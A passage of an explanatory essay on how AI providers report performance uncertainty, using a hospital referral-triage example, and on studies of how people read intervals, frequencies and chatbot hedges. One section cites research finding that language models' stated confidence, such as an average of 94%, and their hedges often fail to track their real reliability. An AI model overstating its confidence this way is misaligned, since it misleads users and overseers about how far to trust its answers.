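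> In March 2026, the company's own staff tested version 3.1 on 400 typed referral letters with full patient histories. Forty family doctors had written ten letters each, all to one teaching hospital. The system processed each letter once, at the default alert threshold, and sorted 92% correctly (95% confidence interval 87% to 95%). It caught 91% of the 32 urgent letters (76% to 97%), missing three, and left 92% of the 368 routine letters unflagged (88% to 95%), raising 29 false alarms. The intervals allow for similarities between letters by the same doctor. Half of the flags in the test were right, but in a clinic where only 2% of letters are urgent, about one flag in five would be right. One weakness of the test is that a single consultant decided which letters were urgent. A second doctor checked a random 100 letters and disagreed about five, and the figures do not allow for this. The company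 has not tested short notes, handwritten letters or letters about children, and the test was too small to compare groups of patients. These figures stop applying if the software version, the alert threshold or the national referral guideline changes, and the company must then repeat the test.

With these figures, the hospital can start to estimate its own risk. If it receives 5,000 letters a month and 8% of them are urgent, the system would miss about 38 urgent letters a month, with a plausible range of 13 to 97. The hospital could not have calculated the estimate or the range from "92% accurate" alone.

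The disagreement between the two doctors could matter more than any of the intervals. If the second doctor is right, about 20 of the 400 letters have the wrong label. In the worst case, all 20 are urgent letters that the consultant marked as routine and the system did not flag. The system would then have caught 29 of 52 urgent letters, or 56%, far below the bottom of the stated interval. The hospital should next ask which five letters the doctors disagreed about and whether the system flagged them.

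The last item gives the statement an expiry condition. Without one, a sales team could still quote the 2026 figures when selling version 5. A change in the share of urgent letters doesn't invalidate the figures, because the hospital can adjust for it.

### Length

One objection to such a statement is that few people will read it. The policy officials whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said they had little time to piece together technical details and needed clear conclusions. The Evaluation Cards site therefore shows the same record in two ways. Researchers see which settings are missing, while other readers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

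Similarly, a hospital could give the full statement to the people who buy and monitor the system, and a few sentences to the nurse. She needs to know how often a flag is wrong, that the system misses some urgent letters, and which letters nobody has tested it on. A shortened statement can omit important results, however. The summary of the Corsight facial recognition test, for example, left out the threshold with the largest gaps between groups.

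It is also unclear how well short formats work. Wilson and colleagues propose a one-page AI Risk Report Card that covers severity of harm, statistical uncertainty, gaps in knowledge and overall risk level. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether it is useful. Reuel and colleagues received mostly positive comments on their cards in interviews and plan a systematic study of how people use them.

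### Cost

Much of the model statement would cost the provider almost nothing. The provider already knows the software version, the number of letters and who wrote them, and anyone with a spreadsheet can calculate the intervals. The expensive parts are a second doctor's time and a test with a larger number of urgent letters. The international network leaves open which practices a tester with little money should put first. The counts of each kind of error and the number of independent sources seem the best place for a buyer to start, since they are cheap to provide and the buyer can calculate much of the rest from them.

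Repeated paperwork is a more serious problem. Reuel and colleagues point out that checklists demand a lot of attention, duplicate work across teams and have not been widely adopted. Their solution is to have software collect the information from existing sources, which reduces the burden but can't recover a setting that nobody wrote down. McCaslin and colleagues instead offer a three-page template, and argue that a common standard saves time for developers writing reports on tight commercial schedules. With either approach, somebody still has to record the details while the test is running.

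### Commercial secrecy

Providers have some good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. Later systems may train on published questions, and details of tests for dangerous knowledge could help somebody misuse a model. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave the sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. A provider with trade secrets could use a similar arrangement, or show the details to a buyer under a confidentiality agreement.

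Secrecy is a much weaker reason for withholding the results themselves. The number of missed letters and the width of an interval do not show anything useful about how the system works. They may embarrass the provider or help a competitor's sales team, but the hospital needs them because they might change its decision.

### Figures chosen to flatter

A provider can follow every rule about intervals and still mislead by choosing which measure to publish. Wilson and colleagues reanalysed tests in which a language model ranked equally qualified job applicants whose names suggested that they were white or Black men. They divided the selection rate of the less favoured group by that of the more favoured one. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 counts as discrimination, and by that measure the model discriminated in 55% of the screenings. With 50 people selected,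 a gap was statistically significant only if the ratio was below about 0.67, and using that threshold instead lowers the figure to 21%.

Each figure has a confidence interval of about one percentage point either way, so a provider could publish only the lower one and appear very precise. Wilson and colleagues suggest reporting the whole range, from about 20% to 57%. The range is more honest because most of the uncertainty is about what should count as discrimination, and a larger test would not reduce that uncertainty.

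Companies can also make a model look better or safer through their choice of what to test and compare. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that tested several versions of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. They also describe safety reports that covered only models with safeguards in place, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypassed them.

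Publishing the raw counts removes much of this freedom. A buyer can use the four counts in the model statement to calculate any of the usual measures the provider left out. Publishing counts at several alert thresholds would be even better.

A hospital can't tell from raw counts whether the provider ran five tests and published only the best one. A public plan that fixes the test set and measures in advance would make selective publication harder. The Evaluation Cards database has a field for a link to such a plan, but the field was empty for every benchmark, although the database was new. A hospital that can't find a plan can ask the provider to state in the contract how many tests it ran and to provide all the results. It can also test the system on its own letters, which the provider did not select.

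## How people read uncertainty about AI performance

A hospital that gets complete figures from a provider still has to pass them on to its staff, who can receive two kinds of message about uncertainty. One is about the whole system, such as that it sorts an estimated 92% of letters correctly and the true figure is probably between 87% and 95%. The other is about a single answer, such as that the system gives only a 55% chance that it sorted this letter correctly.

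Uncertainty about a system's average accuracy is easy to confuse with uncertainty about a single output. If the provider tested 40,000 independent letters, the interval around 92% would shrink to about a quarter of a percentage point either way, but the nurse would be no surer that the letter on the desk was correct.

The managers who buy the system and plan its staffing need the overall error rate and its interval. The nurse mainly needs to know how doubtful each answer is, because she decides which letters to check. She also needs a rough idea of the overall rate to judge how far to rely on answers that come without a warning. Managers who want to base a review rule on the system's confidence scores need to know how well those scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

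### Whether a range costs trust

A provider may worry that reporting an interval will make its product look unreliable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar worry about public statistics, such as unemployment and migration figures. In four online experiments with 4,249 people, some readers saw only a number, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower. The table gives the pooled effects relative to the number alone, in standard deviations.

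| Effect on readers | Numerical range | General statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium, so the range lowered trust only a little and the general statement lowered it a good deal more. The researchers then tested a range on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

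Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison between a numerical range and a general statement of uncertainty with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. On a seven-point scale, adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points, while adding a general statement lowered it by 0.26 points. Only the general statement lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

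A range may reduce trust so little partly because readers take little notice of it. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in the UK, some participants saw a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range from 371 to 1,081. They rated it no more uncertain than other participants rated the forecast alone. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling a range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. The width matters to a hospital, because a catch rate of 91% is much less reassuring if it could be 76%. Translating the range into consequences, such as 13 to 97 missed letters a month, might help, but neither study tested that.

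Both studies also measured trust, which isn't the same as how well readers use a figure. Some loss of trust is reasonable when readers learn that a number is uncertain. The studies covered only uncertainty that a range can express. If a provider has never tested its system on children's letters, it can't honestly express that gap as a range. Wilson and colleagues report some agreement among risk researchers that a probability should come with a judgement of the strength of the evidence behind it. The hospital can learn what to check from a specific caveat of this kind, but not from the vague statement that did badly in the experiments.

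### Intervals for averages and for single cases

Intervals in a chart can mislead people about how much a difference matters to them. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, asked people to imagine competing in a contest to slide a boulder across ice. They could rent a better boulder, which slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. Individual slides varied so much that the better boulder would win only 57% of the time.

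One group saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, which extended about a metre either way. Another saw 95% prediction intervals, the ranges in which 95% of single slides would land, and these extended about 30 metres either way. The analysis covered 1,743 people who passed an attention check. The table gives the results for those whose captions matched their chart.

| Average answer | Saw confidence intervals | Saw prediction intervals | Correct answer |
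|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with the better boulder | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Rent they would pay, for a prize of 250 | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

The correct rent is for somebody who cares only about average winnings. The groups differed by 1.29 standard deviations on the chance of winning, a large effect, and by 0.57 on the rent, a medium one. Explaining both kinds of interval in the caption reduced the difference in rent from 30 to 18.

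In a second experiment, with 1,830 people after the same check, some participants saw a boulder that would win 76% of the time and others saw the 57% boulder, a true difference of 19 points. Those who saw the 76% boulder gave average estimates that were only 3 points higher with confidence intervals and 10 points higher with prediction intervals. Animations that showed one random pair of slides after another worked about as well as prediction intervals.

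*An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. These experts also overestimated treatment effects when a chart showed only how precisely researchers knew the averages. Their judgements were more accurate when the chart also showed how much individual outcomes varied.

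An AI provider could unintentionally mislead a buyer in this way. Suppose a system's accuracy averages 90% across 36 hospitals, with a standard deviation of 3 points between hospitals. The confidence interval for the average runs from 89% to 91%, but the next hospital to buy the system should expect an accuracy between about 84% and 96%. A single hospital needs this wider interval, while the narrow one suits a health ministry buying for the whole country.

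### Error bars and gradient plots

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo observes that when AI labs publish error bars at all, the bars nearly always extend one standard error either way, and often have no clear label. METR was the only exception Arawjo had come across. A bar of that length captures the true value only about 68% of the time.

The label makes a large difference to what a reader should conclude. Suppose two models take separate tests with equal standard errors, and their bars just touch. If the bars show one standard error, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 16% of the time between equally good models. If they show 95% confidence intervals, it would appear about 0.6% of the time. (For models that answered the same questions, neither kind of bar is a substitute for a paired comparison.)

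Some researchers would replace bars altogether. In *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, Correll and Gleicher (2014) compared bar charts with error bars to several alternatives. One was the gradient plot, in which a solid block covers the 95% interval and fades out beyond it. In their experiments, 240 people judged invented polls, weather forecasts and investments.

People reading bar charts tended to think that a value inside the bar was more likely than one the same distance above its top. Gradient plots removed this bias, but their other benefits were small. When people compared two averages, they picked the expected winner about 95% of the time, with no significant difference between chart types. Their confidence averaged 5.21 out of 7 with bar charts and 5.07 with gradient plots. When the difference between the averages was not statistically significant, confidence averaged 4.42 with bar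 charts and 4.15 with the other chart types. Correll and Gleicher say that the practical effect is hard to determine.

Moving the margin of error from the chart into the text below it had a much larger effect. With the margin in the text, people correctly judged whether the true result would probably be above or below a proposed value in only 62% of trials, compared with 92% when the chart had error bars, and they were more confident. A leaderboard that gives its margins of error only in a footnote may therefore be worse than one with ordinary error bars.

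Other studies give only modest support for abandoning bars. *Variable Biases* found that scientists used to reading statistical graphs did better overall with bar charts than with dot, box, violin or density plots. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested eight designs and found that marking the average on an uncertainty chart slightly biased people's judgements and decisions. Arawjo has nevertheless adopted gradient plots in the evalstats software, which is reasonable, but a developer who now publishes unlabelled standard errors would gain more from switching to labelled 95% intervals than from changing the chart's shape.

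### "15 of 100 alerts are right"

Text can mislead as easily as a chart. If the nurse is told that a screener has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and that 1% of letters are urgent, she has enough information to work out how often an alert is right, but few people can do the calculation. Natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from one imagined group, make it easier. In the earlier comparison of two clinics, for example, 90 of the screener's 585 alerts were right at this base rate, or about 15 of every 100.

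Hofman and colleagues cite research in which expressing a probability as "1 out of 10" instead of "10%" improved people's judgements. For problems like the nurse's, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles found that about 4% of people reached the right answer from probabilities and about 24% from natural frequencies. Since about three-quarters of people still got it wrong with natural frequencies, the deployer should do the calculation and give the nurse the result. The choice between "15 of 100 alerts are right" and "15% of alerts are right" then probably matters less, although the first makes it clearer that the figure is a share of alerts and not of urgent letters.

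Words such as "likely" avoid arithmetic, but Van der Bles and colleagues describe a large body of research that found considerable variation in how people interpret them. For example, US intelligence analysts agreed in 1951 that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who had led the work, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If a hospital's system marks letters as "probably routine", one nurse might check them all and another none. Printing a number beside the word would reduce this problem, provided the number is calibrated.

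### What readers infer from an answer's wording

A chatbot usually doesn't state its confidence as a number, so users judge it from the prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about confidence is lost between the model and the user. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and took each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

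In the first experiment, with 122 people, the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 or 0.60, slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

Another 179 people saw explanations that differed in wording and length. They were much less confident in an answer when the explanation included "I am not sure" than when it included "I am sure". Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so length alone can lead people to trust a model more than they should.

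The researchers then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model that always hedged appropriately. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the user has no better one, and most participants knew little about the subjects. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

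Hedges can help people make better decisions when they use AI. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine began its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

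### Hedges in the wrong places

These benefits depend on a system hedging when it is likely to be wrong. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that models' expressions of doubt often do not track their internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were.

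*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges placed on exactly the turns the AI got wrong, and hedges the AI placed itself. With the first kind, people's acceptance of wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the AI chose where to hedge, 69% of its hedges fell on mistakes. Acceptance of those mistakes fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the correct turns it hedged also fell, from 87% to 49%.

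By those figures, 100 of the system's own hedges would lead people to accept about 11 fewer mistakes and reject about 11 more correct answers. That would be worthwhile only if a mistake did much more harm than a needless check. The estimates are rough because the perfect hedges covered only 36 wrong turns and the changes with the system's own hedges were not statistically significant.

Where a system shows its uncertainty can also affect how people respond. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marked on single words or parts of words, on the relations an answer asserts, and on the whole answer. Marking words made people agree with the AI more often overall. Marking relations made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches, and they reported relying on the AI more. This is probably because people treated the markings as a check that somebody had already done.

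### Whether users should see uncertainty at all

Results like these have led to disagreement about what to do with a system's uncertainty. The system can show it to users and let them decide what to check. Or the deployer can build it into the procedure, for example by sending a doctor every letter for which the system's confidence falls below a set level, so that the nurse never has to interpret a score.

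The main argument for showing users a system's uncertainty is that they often know things the system doesn't. A nurse may remember that a certain doctor always understates symptoms. If a letter from that doctor scored 70%, the nurse would have good reason to read it. Another argument, made in a 2026 paper that *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* cites, is that people can trust a system with imperfect knowledge as long as it communicates its uncertainty honestly.

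The case for rules is strongest when users can't judge the answer themselves or have no time to check it. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study could see which answers were doubtful but couldn't improve on them. A rule could have sent those questions to someone who knew the subject. Rules also ensure that answers with the same score are handled the same way, which matters because two nurses may react differently to the same warning.

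Rules that use a model's confidence scores to decide which answers a person should review can send many correct answers to review, because the scores are imperfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71, which is within the usual range for factual questions. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the system would keep about 380 and send about 620 to a person, including 390 correct ones. If reviewing an answer takes a person as long as producing one, the system saves at most 38% of the work.

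A third option is to change how people work with the system. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they accept an answer, may reduce overreliance but takes more effort. For example, a nurse might have to sort a letter herself before she sees the system's flag. Giving users access to sources may help them spot wrong answers, but citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer.

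The experiments mostly compare ways of showing uncertainty with each other or with showing none, so they are only indirect evidence on whether a review rule would work better. They suggest that the choice between showing uncertainty and using a review rule should depend on what the user can do with a warning. A specialist with time to check an answer can use a confidence score, but a rule that sends doubtful letters to a doctor seems safer for a nurse with hundreds to book.

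Even then, the hospital should tell the nurse how often the remaining letters are wrong. Otherwise she may assume that no warning means the system is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* provides weak evidence of this. People accepted 62% of the mistakes that the system failed to hedge, compared with 56% when it never hedged.
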